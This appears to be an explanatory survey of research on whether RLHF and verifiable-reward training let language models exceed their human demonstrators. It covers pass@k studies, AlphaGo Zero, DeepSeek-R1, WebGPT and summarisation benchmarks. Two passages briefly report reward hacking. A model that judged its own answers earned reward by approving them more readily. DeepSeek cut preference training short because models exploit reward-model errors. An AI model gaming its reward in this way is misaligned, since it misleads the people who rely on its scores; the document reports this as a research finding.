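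Swamy and colleagues proved that, under ideal conditions, training a language model through a reward model gives the same result as training it directly on preferences. This holds if the two models can represent the same set of preferences and training finds the best solution in each case. They also proved that a simplified version of SPIN, the self-play method that always counts the demonstration as the winner, changes a model on average in exactly the same way as SFT.

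In practice, however, training a separate reward model helps. Swamy and colleagues tested this by training language models to summarise text, using a dataset of human preferences between summaries. They trained some models on these preferences with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no reward model. For others, they first trained a reward model on the same preferences. The language model then wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the researchers ran DPO with the top summary as the chosen one and the bottom summary as the rejected one.

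Both groups started from the same model and used the same settings and number of training steps. With GPT-4o as the judge, the models that trained on their own ranked summaries had a win rate 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and this advantage stayed about the same with smaller fractions of the human data. A round of sampling and ranking, with no new human judgements, also improved models that had already trained directly on the choices.

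The researchers tested two explanations for the difference, and the results supported neither. The first was that the extra summaries helped only by giving the model more to learn from. In that case, adding more prompts should have helped further, but nearly tripling the amount of data hardly changed the win rate. The second was that reward models make better use of varied data, such as the human dataset, which compared summaries from many different models. But sampling and ranking still improved the directly trained version when the researchers replaced that dataset with comparisons between summaries from a single model.

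The explanation they favour is the generation–verification gap, the difference between how hard it is to produce a good answer and how hard it is to recognise one. In their maze example, a reward model only has to learn that a good route reaches the goal without going through a wall, which may take only a few examples. A model that has to find the route itself must learn which direction to take from every point in the maze.

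If summaries are like this, the human choices may be enough to teach a reward model roughly what a good summary is, but too few to teach a language model directly how to write one. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the ways of writing that do well by some fairly simple standard. It uses computation to work out what people's choices imply, without adding information about what they want. Similarly, the rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but finding it takes a great deal of work.

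Two other results fit this explanation. Reward models predicted held-out choices more accurately than language models trained directly on the same data. In picking the best of the language model's summaries, a much smaller reward model did almost as well as one the same size as the language model, which suggests that judging summaries is simpler than writing them.

The explanation also predicts when the advantage should disappear, and Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases:

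- Two-word summaries. With so little to write, producing a summary should be about as easy to learn as judging one. Sampling and ranking improved the win rate by only about one percentage point at best.
- Summaries scored by ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words from a human-written reference summary appear in the same order. To judge by this measure, a reward model effectively has to know the reference summary, and a model that knows the reference can simply write it out. Sampling and ranking gave no improvement here. Another pass of direct training did help slightly, so the models had not reached the highest possible score.

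The ROUGE-L experiment is especially convincing because it changes the standard of judgement while keeping the texts and summary length the same. Still, all these experiments concern summarisation, and Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against this explanation than against the others.

The puzzle is also less serious for Llama 2-Chat than for these experiments, because each new batch of comparisons did add information about how annotators judged kinds of answers that earlier versions hadn't produced.

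### Measurements of the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the generation–verification gap into something they could measure. If $J$ is the average score of a set of answers, then

$$\text{gap} = J(\text{answers after selection}) - J(\text{all answers})$$

By this definition, the gap in the 16-answer example is 1.77 with the perfect judge and 1.25 with the judge whose error is 1.

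Researchers tested pretrained models from several families, with no further training. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question and then rated its own answers. They kept the highly rated answers and checked them against the correct solutions.

On two sets of maths problems, the smallest models gained nothing from selecting answers by rating them. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 solved a fair number of the problems, but with nearly every rating method, its selected answers were no more accurate than the rest. Larger models did gain accuracy from selection. With the more reliable rating methods, that gain, as a share of the remaining room for improvement, grew steadily with the amount of computation used in pretraining.

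Song and colleagues also trained each model on the answers it had selected from its own output, then repeated the process. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for models of different sizes.

Maths problems have known solutions, which makes the gap easy to measure. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, looked for it in short stories, where quality is a matter of judgement. Models from the Qwen3 family wrote several stories for each prompt and chose the best by comparing every pair. GPT-5.2 then compared these picks with ordinary stories from the same model, and preferred the picks more than half the time even when the Qwen3 model had only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for the 8-billion-parameter model than for the 4-billion-parameter one.

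They then used these judgements for training. The model wrote eight stories for a prompt, and a frozen copy of the original model compared them in pairs on a criterion such as plot coherence. Each story's reward was the share of comparisons it won. The researchers added a new criterion every 100 steps, because models trained for longer on one criterion kept improving on it while their stories got worse overall.

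Larger models improved more. A model with 0.6 billion parameters beat its original version 54.6% of the time after this training, and one with 14 billion parameters did so 75.2% of the time. Three professional human annotators also each compared 500 pairs of stories from the 4-billion-parameter model, and they preferred the trained version's stories 70.5% of the time.

The judge was a copy of the original model, so this is good evidence that a judge can improve a writer without being a better writer itself. However, the researchers supplied the criteria, so the judgments didn't come entirely from the model. Even after training, the 4-billion-parameter model won only 27.9% of its comparisons with the untrained 14-billion-parameter one. None of these comparisons included stories written by people.

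A model's own judgement isn't always good enough to learn from. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, trained a model called Command R7B to follow precise instructions, such as using certain keywords or staying within a length limit. A second model checked each answer against a list of requirements, and the reward depended on how many it judged the answer to have met. The researchers then measured the trained model's performance with an automatic test:

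| Judge during training | Score on the test |
|---|---|
| No training | 73.89% |
| The original model | 73.83% |
| A model with 20 billion parameters | 82.41% |
| A model with 120 billion parameters | 84.00% |

When the judge changed along with the writer, the score fell to 55.1%. One model did both jobs, so it could earn more reward by approving its own answers more readily, without writing better ones. Several safeguards, including training the judge on examples with known labels, raised the score to 77.02%, still well below the results with a stronger judge.

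Self-judgement worked for stories but not for instructions, perhaps because the tasks differ. A model that loses count of its words while writing will probably miscount them when checking. The form of the judgement may also matter. Dash and colleagues asked the judge whether each requirement was met, while Motwani and colleagues asked which of two stories was better. When Motwani and colleagues replaced these comparisons with absolute scores, the 4-billion-parameter model's win rate against its original version fell from 73.9% to 55.7%.

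A judge's accuracy also depends on how much it has to assess at once. Dash and colleagues found that the 20-billion-parameter judge approved only 47.7% of the answers that met every requirement when it assessed each answer as a whole. When it checked requirements one at a time, it recognised 87.3% of the requirements that had been met. An annotator choosing between two long answers has to make a similar overall judgement.

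### Where judging is no easier than writing

For some questions, recognising the right answer takes the same knowledge as giving it. When Song and colleagues tested this with trivia, the largest Qwen-2 model answered 41% of the questions correctly, and using its own ratings to choose among its answers changed that score by less than one percentage point. A model that doesn't know when a bridge opened can't tell which of its guesses is right, and neither can an annotator who doesn't know and doesn't look it up.

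Other answers are easy to check in principle, but the judge still has to be able to do it. A completed sudoku, for example, is much easier to check than to solve. On four-by-four puzzles, selection raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion parameters, from about 9% to 26%, while the versions with 7 billion parameters or fewer gained essentially nothing. Song and colleagues suggest that checking a sudoku still requires some reasoning, which the smaller models couldn't do reliably even with explicit guidelines.

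Requests to a chatbot often involve some qualities that are easy to judge and others that are hard. If the request is for a poem to help someone memorise the elements, anyone can hear whether it rhymes and check the order of the elements against a periodic table. It's harder to tell whether the poem would help someone remember them. With a medical question, an annotator might see that one answer is clearer but miss that it gives the wrong dose. Her choice would then teach the reward model to favour clarity, and the chatbot could learn to explain medicine more clearly than she does without getting any better at medicine.

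Choosing between answers also gets harder as the writer gets better. When Song and colleagues had one model judge another's answers, better judges produced larger gains, but better writers produced smaller ones because their mistakes were harder to spot. When a small model judged a larger one, selection didn't always help. Meta's annotators faced a similar problem, because Llama 2-Chat kept improving from batch to batch and there is no reason to think their judgement improved as quickly.

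## Does training find new answers or favour ones the model could already write?

Meta's team wrote of trajectories beyond even the best annotators. They could have meant that a model writes answers no annotator would write, or that training gives it abilities its earlier version lacked. Only the first is true if, for example, no annotator would write a superb poem about the periodic table but the model already wrote one occasionally before RLHF.

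If training only favours answers that a model could already write, then training on people's choices can only bring out answers the model could write after pretraining. Researchers have studied this mostly in maths and programming, where a program can check each answer.

### Success in many attempts

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, then

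$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@256 of 0.994. If training raises its success rate to 60%, the model becomes thirty times as likely to solve the problem in one attempt, but its pass@256 rises by less than one percentage point. A large gain at $k = 1$ with no gain at large $k$ therefore suggests that training favoured solutions the model could already produce.

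Researchers can't observe $p$, so they draw $n$ answers, count the correct ones, $c$, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of $k$ answers that contain no correct answer. If one of ten answers is correct, the estimate of pass@5 is 0.5.

Two models can have the same average success rate on a test but very different pass@k. A model that solves every problem one time in ten averages 10%, and so does a model that always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest. With 256 attempts per problem, the first model solves practically every problem, while the second still solves 10%.

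There is also no sharp line between what a model can and can't write. A model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so with an enormous number of attempts it would produce every solution. In practice, a few hundred attempts give a rough test of what it can write. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will still fail all 256 of 256 attempts about 8% of the time, so some apparently new solutions are just luck.

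### Base models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) used pass@k to compare models' answers to maths, programming and image-based problems before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as matching a known final answer or running unit tests. For maths they used versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and they typically drew 128, 256 or 1,024 answers to each problem.

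The trained models did better at small $k$, but as $k$ grew, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva maths test, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at $k = 128$.

One experiment followed a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 through training with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The results on 821 maths problems that the researchers had kept out of training were:

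| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. On a sample of about fifty programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved all but one of those.

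A model can reach the right answer to a maths problem by accident, especially over 1,024 attempts, so the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On a set of school maths problems, the base model had at least one valid solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25, so lucky guesses don't explain the result on this set.

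This is strong evidence that RLVR, as practised in early 2025, mainly made models more reliable. The evidence that it also narrows what they can solve is more mixed. When Yue and colleagues compared six training algorithms, three of the trained models scored slightly above the base model at $k = 256$ on the held-out problems, and all six did on a second test, MATH500. The narrowing in that experiment became clear only with longer training.

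They found the opposite pattern for distillation, in which a model imitates the worked solutions of a stronger one. A 7-billion-parameter model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger reasoning model, scored well above its base model at every $k$. So imitation extended the range of problems the model could solve, which reinforcement learning had not done. This fits poorly with Meta's account, in which demonstrations impose the limit and feedback removes it. Demonstrations can teach a model something it couldn't have found in its own answers, as long as whoever writes them is better at the task than the model.

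### Problems that became solvable

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *The Invisible Leash?* by counting individual questions. After RLVR, more questions went from having a verified solution to having none than the other way round. But some questions did gain one, and the later dispute is largely about how much those gains matter.

ProRL, a 2025 paper by Liu and colleagues, made the best-known case that training can find new answers. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), it argued that prolonged reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve some problems that the base model fails even with extensive sampling. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes the gains as coming on tasks where the base model did poorly, specifically puzzles about two-dimensional shapes made of letters. It also notes that the training data in such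 studies tends to be large and mixed, which makes it hard to tell how a model acquired a new strategy.

*RL Grokking Recipe* therefore used families of synthetic puzzles that call for unfamiliar strategies. In one family, with 742 puzzles for training and 100 for testing, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model found no complete solution in 128 attempts per puzzle. GRPO compares each answer with the average for its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer fails. The researchers instead trained the model in stages, and afterwards it solved the whole family. A rise from 0% to 100% is hard to describe as just a change of preference among answers the model could already write, although this is one family of puzzles, chosen to be unlike the model's earlier training.

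In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) question Yue and colleagues' interpretation of a falling pass@256. In a common setup, the model makes eight attempts at each training problem. If even one succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight, which already makes pass@256 indistinguishable from 1. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it keeps concentrating the model on the solutions it already produces most often, which can make it lose rarer solutions to other problems. Overall pass@256 can therefore fall even while the model gains some new solutions.

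They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model in this way for 20 passes over its training problems. Between the fifth pass and the last, its single-attempt success rate on two harder tests barely changed, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Early in training, the model solved some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it no longer solved a larger number that the base model had solved. Both counts probably include problems whose true success rate changed little, because solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts depends partly on luck.

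In a second test, which avoids that difficulty, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests, so the fall isn't inevitable. It is less clear that the model learned anything new. Eight failures show only which answers to avoid, so training moves probability from those answers to alternatives the model could already write.

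*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) offers an explanation that partly reconciles the two sides. A long solution succeeds only if every step does, so the chance of success shrinks exponentially with length. Suppose a solution has 50 steps and the model independently gets each one right 80% of the time. It completes the solution about once in 70,000 attempts, and its chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 0.4%. If training on easier problems raises the success rate per step to 95%, the model completes the solution in about 8% of attempts, and its pass@256 is practically 100%. The model can now solve a problem that had been out of reach, using only steps it could already do.

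Researchers have also looked inside models for signs of new abilities, with mixed results. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features that had no measurable link to reasoning at the start of training but a significant link by the end, and described them as direct evidence of new behaviour. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) studied how models represent errors in arithmetic and concluded that RLVR changes models' outputs but not those representations. Both could be right, since arithmetic errors are a small part of reasoning. A feature might also have existed from the start and only later become useful for reasoning.

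These results suggest that RLVR usually makes a model more reliable at producing solutions it could already write, and sometimes lets it find new ones. New solutions seem most likely when a problem breaks down into steps the model can already do, or when training gives the model some way to improve before it first solves the whole problem.

### AlphaGo Zero

Training created new abilities much more clearly in the game of Go. DeepMind's earlier Go programs first learned from thousands of games between people, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) recount in *AlphaGo Zero*. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the full account of the 2017 work, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues warn that even reliable expert data "may impose a ceiling". Meta's team made almost the same claim about annotators six years later. DeepMind gave AlphaGo Zero only the rules, and it began by playing at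 random.

AlphaGo Zero combines a neural network with a search. In each position, the network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and the search uses these estimates to explore 1,600 continuations. The search usually picks better moves than the network's first suggestions. AlphaGo Zero also learns by imitation, because training adjusts the network to match the moves its own search chose. The network is trained to predict the winner as well, and both changes make the next search stronger.

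To compare this with learning from people, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict the moves in expert games. This network predicted human moves better than AlphaGo Zero did and, at first, was the stronger player. But AlphaGo Zero beat it within the first 24 hours of training and ended up much stronger. After three days, AlphaGo Zero also won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

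AlphaGo Zero predicted expert moves less accurately than a network trained to imitate them, but it played Go better. This shows that resembling experts and doing well are different goals. AlphaGo Zero found several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, then later favoured variations they hadn't known. Choosing those variations would have made an imitator less accurate at predicting professionals' moves.

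A version of AlphaGo Zero that trained for 40 days also beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had the same basic design but used human data. It differed in other ways, including some hand-designed inputs, so human data isn't the only possible reason it lost.

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves, so it had no existing skill for training to bring out, and what it learned was new. Yue and colleagues suggest that language models behave differently because they depend on pretraining. There are vastly more possible texts than Go moves, so a model that wrote at random would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining gets it started, but also keeps the model's attempts close to what it already tends to write. Answers that stray far from this are mostly nonsense, which training discourages.

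### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to give a language model some of AlphaGo Zero's freedom from human examples. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that imitating human reasoning caps a model's performance at that of the examples and stops it from finding better, "non-human-like" ways to reason. DeepSeek's researchers created DeepSeek-R1-Zero by training a pretrained model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, with GRPO, without supervised fine-tuning first.

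The model had to put its reasoning and its final answer in separate marked sections, and it earned a reward for doing so and for getting the answer right. The reward did not favour any particular way of reasoning. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training ran for 10,400 steps.

During training, the model's single-attempt success rate on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average for human contestants. When it took the most common of several answers, it reached 86.7%. Its reasoning grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point it suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often while reconsidering a solution.

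This is impressive evidence that a model can become very good at contest maths without demonstrations of reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether the ability was new. The figures are for single attempts, and a model that averaged 15.6% before training could have had a pass@256 anywhere from 15.6% to nearly 100%. Guo and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which training unlocks. Yue and colleagues found long solutions with some reflection among the answers of a small Qwen base model, so at least some of this behaviour can exist before reinforcement learning.

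R1-Zero was also unpleasant to use. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at writing and at answering open questions. To fix this, the team built DeepSeek-R1 in several stages. They began with thousands of curated examples of reasoning in a more conversational, human style. They then alternated reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on selected answers and on other material, such as writing. The scores at each stage show what this gained and cost:

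| Model | AIME 2024 | Chinese school maths olympiad 2024 | Instruction-following (IF-Eval) | Preference test (AlpacaEval 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 88.1 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| After curated examples | 59.0 | 58.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0 | 73.9 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| After fine-tuning on mixed data | 78.1 | 77.3 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Final R1 | 79.8 | 78.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

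The model that learned from the curated examples was far better than R1-Zero at following instructions but worse at maths. Guo and colleagues attribute its weaker maths to the small number of examples. The final model slightly beat R1-Zero on the AIME but scored nine points lower on the Chinese olympiad. That gap fits their suspicion that human patterns restrict a model, but other differences between the two models could also explain it. The final model had to keep its reasoning in one language, which the team found slightly reduced its performance, and its training differed in many other ways.

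The examples restored the form of the answer. A check on the final number doesn't reward a model for writing readably or penalise it for mixing two languages in one argument. People who write or edit examples convey such expectations without having to define them.

### When demonstrations are already perfect

Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured how much reinforcement learning adds after demonstrations, and found that it added almost nothing. They invented 1,877 tasks in which a model has to work out why the training of an AI system went wrong, using its settings and logs. A program graded each answer and gave partial credit. The model was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, and the average scores out of 1 were:

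| Training | Harder tasks | Tasks in unfamiliar forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| GRPO only | 0.325 | 0.370 |
| 1,200 demonstrations | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then GRPO | 0.830 | 0.858 |

The benefit of GRPO after demonstrations was tested on two groups of tasks chosen before the main experiment. On the harder tasks, GRPO added 0.22 points out of 100, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.51, so the true effect could be zero. On tasks in unfamiliar forms, it added 0.33 points, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.68.

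They suggest that the gains were small because the fine-tuned model mostly repeated its remaining mistakes. On more than half of the tasks it hadn't mastered, three attempts earned identical scores. GRPO learns from differences in score between answers to the same question, so it had little to learn from. An annotator choosing between two answers faces the same limitation, because the choice can't steer the model away from an error that both answers contain.

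The program that generated the tasks also produced the demonstrations, and it had the correct answers because it had created the faults. Since no person wrote the demonstrations, this result is not evidence against a human ceiling. Sagtani and Garg acknowledge that generating demonstrations this way maximises their quality and favours fine-tuning. Imitating perfect answers does not hold a model below perfection, so there is no such limit for reinforcement learning to remove.

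The amount of reinforcement learning was also tiny. Based on each team's reported settings, the model wrote about 7,700 answers during GRPO, while R1-Zero wrote more than five million. Sagtani and Garg limit their claim to this scale and to one small model, and they ran the training only once. Their result is still useful for deciding what to pay for. Where correct demonstrations are cheap, they can teach a model most of a task very quickly. Researchers who compare reinforcement learning only with the untrained model may therefore credit it with gains that demonstrations would have brought.

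### From correct answers to preferred ones

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tasks with automatic checks, while Meta's claim was about writing that people judge. The argument that training favours existing answers still applies fairly well to such writing. In the earlier example of sixteen answers, about 7% of the model's attempts were better than the annotator's before any training, so it had a 67% chance of beating her at least once in sixteen attempts. If people can recognise those better answers, training can make the model produce them routinely, and it will surpass her without gaining a new ability.

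Evidence that training can create new abilities is harder to apply to writing judged by people. In Go, the rules decide who wins, so an odd-looking move that works is rewarded even if no expert understands it. An annotator may reject an answer just because it is unusual. Even when good work is easier to recognise than to produce, training on preferences rewards a new kind of answer only if the annotator sees its value.

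Preferences also become less reliable the longer a model trains on them. Guo and colleagues used preference rewards for only the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in DeepSeek-R1's last training stage, because they found that more could lead the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. DeepSeek-V3, rather than people, had judged the pairs of answers used to train the reward model on helpfulness. R1-Zero could train for 10,400 steps because a wrong answer to a maths problem is still marked wrong if it sounds persuasive. If new abilities appear only after long training, as ProRL suggests, preference training may have to stop too early to produce them.

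Pass@k has no clear equivalent for writing, because there is no agreed point at which a poem counts as solved. Meta's curves of the highest score among N answers come close, but the scores come from a reward model rather than people. A better test would have people compare the best of many poems from the pretrained model with the best of the same number from the model after RLHF. If the pretrained model's best poems were as good, RLHF would have made good poems more common without enabling the model to write better ones. The pretrained model's best poems might even be better, because training on preferences tends to narrow a model's style.

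## Do models outwrite the annotators who supplied their examples?

The Llama 2 paper compares models' answers with human-written ones only in an informal check of 180 examples. Teams at OpenAI and Anthropic had already made such comparisons between 2020 and 2022, and in each case people preferred the model's answers more than half the time. Interpreting these results requires knowing how models trained only on demonstrations did against the same writers, and how good the writers' answers were.

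### Summaries of Reddit posts

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI models to summarise Reddit posts. They began with supervised fine-tuning on summaries that people had added to their own posts, each 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then used RLHF, with hired labellers choosing between pairs of summaries.

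Labellers preferred summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters to the posters' own 61% of the time. They preferred summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only to imitate the posters, 43% of the time. For an RLHF model with 6.7 billion parameters, the figure was still about 65% after adjusting for summary length. Labellers gave full marks for overall quality to 45% of that model's summaries, 23% of the posters', and 20% of those from a model of the same size trained only to imitate the posters.

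Models trained only with supervised fine-tuning did worse than the people they imitated, even though the team used a temperature of 0 for every model, the setting that let chess models outplay the players they learned from. This is the clearest evidence in these early studies that feedback let models outwrite their annotators.

However, the test put demonstrations at a disadvantage. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers detailed instructions, regular feedback and sometimes video calls to discuss disagreements, and the labellers spent thousands of hours on the comparisons. The Reddit users who wrote the demonstrations had no training. A fair test would have spent similar effort on writing good demonstrations, which the team ruled out as too expensive. Some of RLHF's advantage may therefore come from the quality of the human data rather than its form.

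The Reddit users were also writing for people who could read the full post, whereas the labellers judged how well each summary would serve someone who couldn't. In one example, a 20-year-old asks for advice about a first date at the beach. His own summary says he is terrified and asks what to bring. The RLHF model's summary adds that the date is tomorrow and that they are cycling there, which is useful mainly to someone who hasn't seen the post. Details like these make a summary longer, and differences in length explain about a third of the gap between the RLHF model and the imitator at 6.7 billion parameters.

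### Answers from a model that could search the web

In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues removed much of this mismatch. They trained versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, to search the web and write answers with references, mostly to questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Contractors first answered about 6,000 questions using the same text-based browser as the model. Contractors then compared about 21,500 pairs of model-written answers. The instructions for both jobs stressed similar qualities, such as relevance, coherence and support from trustworthy sources.

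The best system, a 175-billion-parameter model trained to imitate the demonstrations, wrote 64 answers to each question and returned the one that a reward model scored highest. Judges preferred its answers to the demonstrators' 56% of the time, with ties counted as half a win for each side. A different group of judges, new contractors with much simpler instructions, preferred its answers to the most popular ones on Reddit 69% of the time.

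Nakano and colleagues take the 56% as a sign that human feedback is essential, since imitation alone shouldn't be expected to pass 50%. They add that it might do so by being less noisy than the people it copies. Their main evaluation against the demonstrators only included models that chose among several answers, but their other results allow an estimate for imitation alone. The best-of-64 system beat the version that only imitated 68% of the time. If preferences behave like Elo ratings, as the reward model assumes, we can subtract one advantage from the other:

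$$\ln\frac{0.56}{0.44} - \ln\frac{0.68}{0.32} \approx -0.51$$

This corresponds to a win rate of about 37% against the demonstrators. The same calculation works for a version that they trained with reinforcement learning and that wrote only one answer per question:

| Version of the 175-billion-parameter model | Win rate against imitation alone | Win rate against the demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
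| Imitation alone | – | about 37% (estimate) |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 58% | about 45% (estimate) |
| Imitation, then best of 64 answers | 68% | 56% (measured) |

These estimates are rough, but they suggest that no version of the system would have beaten the demonstrators by writing a single answer. The system beat them by writing 64 answers and keeping one, while each demonstrator wrote only one.

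WebGPT's figures also allow a rough version of the test that was too expensive for the summaries. A comparison took about 10 minutes and a demonstration about 15, so the 16,000 comparisons used to train the reward model took around 2,700 hours. In that time, contractors could have written about 10,700 more demonstrations, bringing the total to 2.7 times the original number. Nakano and colleagues found that each doubling of the demonstrations raised a model's score by about 0.13, on a scale where a one-point lead means winning 73% of the time. At that rate, an imitator trained with the extra demonstrations would beat the original imitator about 55% of the time. Reinforcement learning beat the original 58% of the time, and choosing among 64 answers beat it 68% of the time. Comparisons still look like the better use of contractors' time, but their advantage is small unless the model generates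 many answers to choose from.

### Conversations by hired writers

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) compared an Anthropic chatbot with professional writers, whom they asked to compose conversations in which an assistant gives high-quality, helpful and honest responses. Crowdworkers preferred the chatbot's responses about 57% of the time. Bai and colleagues caution that the result may not reflect performance on real tasks and that nobody was trying to make the chatbot fail.

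This study can't show whether supervised fine-tuning alone would have won, because the team didn't use it. They prepared their models with a step that they compare to simple prompting, and did the rest of the fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. The chatbot therefore never imitated the writers it competed with, so their ability couldn't have limited it in the way Meta's team described. The result is better evidence that crowdworkers' choices can train a model to write answers that crowdworkers prefer to a professional's.

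The chatbot had an advantage with these judges because it had learned what crowdworkers like from many thousands of their choices, while the writers had to guess. The models in the two OpenAI studies had a similar advantage, because labellers using the same criteria as the studies' judges had supplied their training comparisons.

### When the reference is weak

The win over Reddit users shows how much the result of a comparison depends on the human-written answer, usually called the reference. Researchers often use text that people wrote for another purpose as references, because it is free and plentiful. News summaries are an extreme case. One popular dataset uses the bullet-point highlights that accompany articles on the CNN and Daily Mail websites.

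When Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries of these articles out of 7, the highlights averaged 5.54. The first three sentences of the article, copied unchanged, averaged 6.23. Those sentences were longer than the highlights, but the team estimated that they would still have scored 5.68 at the same length. T5, a model fine-tuned to imitate the highlights, scored 5.92 with summaries about as long as the highlights.

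The team were surprised and looked at 20 cases where labellers had strongly preferred the three sentences. In 13 of them, the highlights left out a key point, often because they were written for people who had already seen the headline. In 10, the highlights contained information missing from the article. The labellers' low ratings were reasonable, but a journalist who assumed that readers could see the headline hadn't done a bad job.

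Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, found the same weakness in a larger evaluation. Crowdworkers rated summaries for faithfulness to the article (0 or 1) and for coherence and relevance (1 to 5). The articles came from the CNN and Daily Mail dataset and from XSUM, a dataset of BBC articles whose references are their opening sentences. The table compares the references with Pegasus, a model fine-tuned on them, and Instruct Davinci, an OpenAI model that received only an instruction to summarise:

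| Dataset and summaries | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail: references | 0.84 | 3.20 | 3.94 |
| CNN/Daily Mail: Pegasus | 0.97 | 3.93 | 4.38 |
| CNN/Daily Mail: Instruct Davinci | 0.99 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| XSUM: references | 0.37 | 4.13 | 3.00 |
| XSUM: Pegasus | 0.57 | 4.73 | 3.85 |
| XSUM: Instruct Davinci | 0.97 | 4.41 | 4.28 |

Pegasus beat the references it had learned from on every measure. The team generated its summaries with a search for a highly probable summary, which has much the same effect as a low temperature, so Pegasus probably avoided many of the references' one-off faults. But its summaries of BBC articles were faithful only 57% of the time. The dataset removes each article's opening sentence and uses it as the reference, so the reference often contains facts missing from the remaining text. When most references share this fault, a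 model that imitates them learns to add unsupported facts too. Even five of these references, shown as examples in the prompt, reduced Instruct Davinci's faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77.

Zhang and colleagues then commissioned better summaries. They hired six freelancers who had written things like blog posts and product descriptions, and chose them for their work on five trial articles. The freelancers earned $4 for each article, which took 12 to 15 minutes, and wrote about 50 words as if for a newsletter. Crowdworkers rated their summaries far above the references and about level with the model's:

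| Summaries, both datasets together | Faithfulness | Coherence | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original references | 0.64 | 3.59 | 3.45 |
| Freelance writers | 0.93 | 4.39 | 4.26 |
| Instruct Davinci | 0.98 | 4.26 | 4.40 |

The model had clearly beaten less skilled writers, but when six annotators compared 100 pairs of summaries blind, they split about evenly overall between the model and the freelancers. They hardly agreed on which summaries were better, scoring 0.07 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The freelancers rephrased the article, while the model copied long stretches of it, and each annotator seems to have fairly consistently preferred one style.

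One annotator, who had also been among the freelance writers, wrote in the rephrasing style but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time. Zhang and colleagues see a gap between how people write and what they like to read, which is close to Meta's fourth claim, that people can judge answers that are better than the ones they write. But 57% of 100 pairs is within the range we'd expect from someone with no preference.

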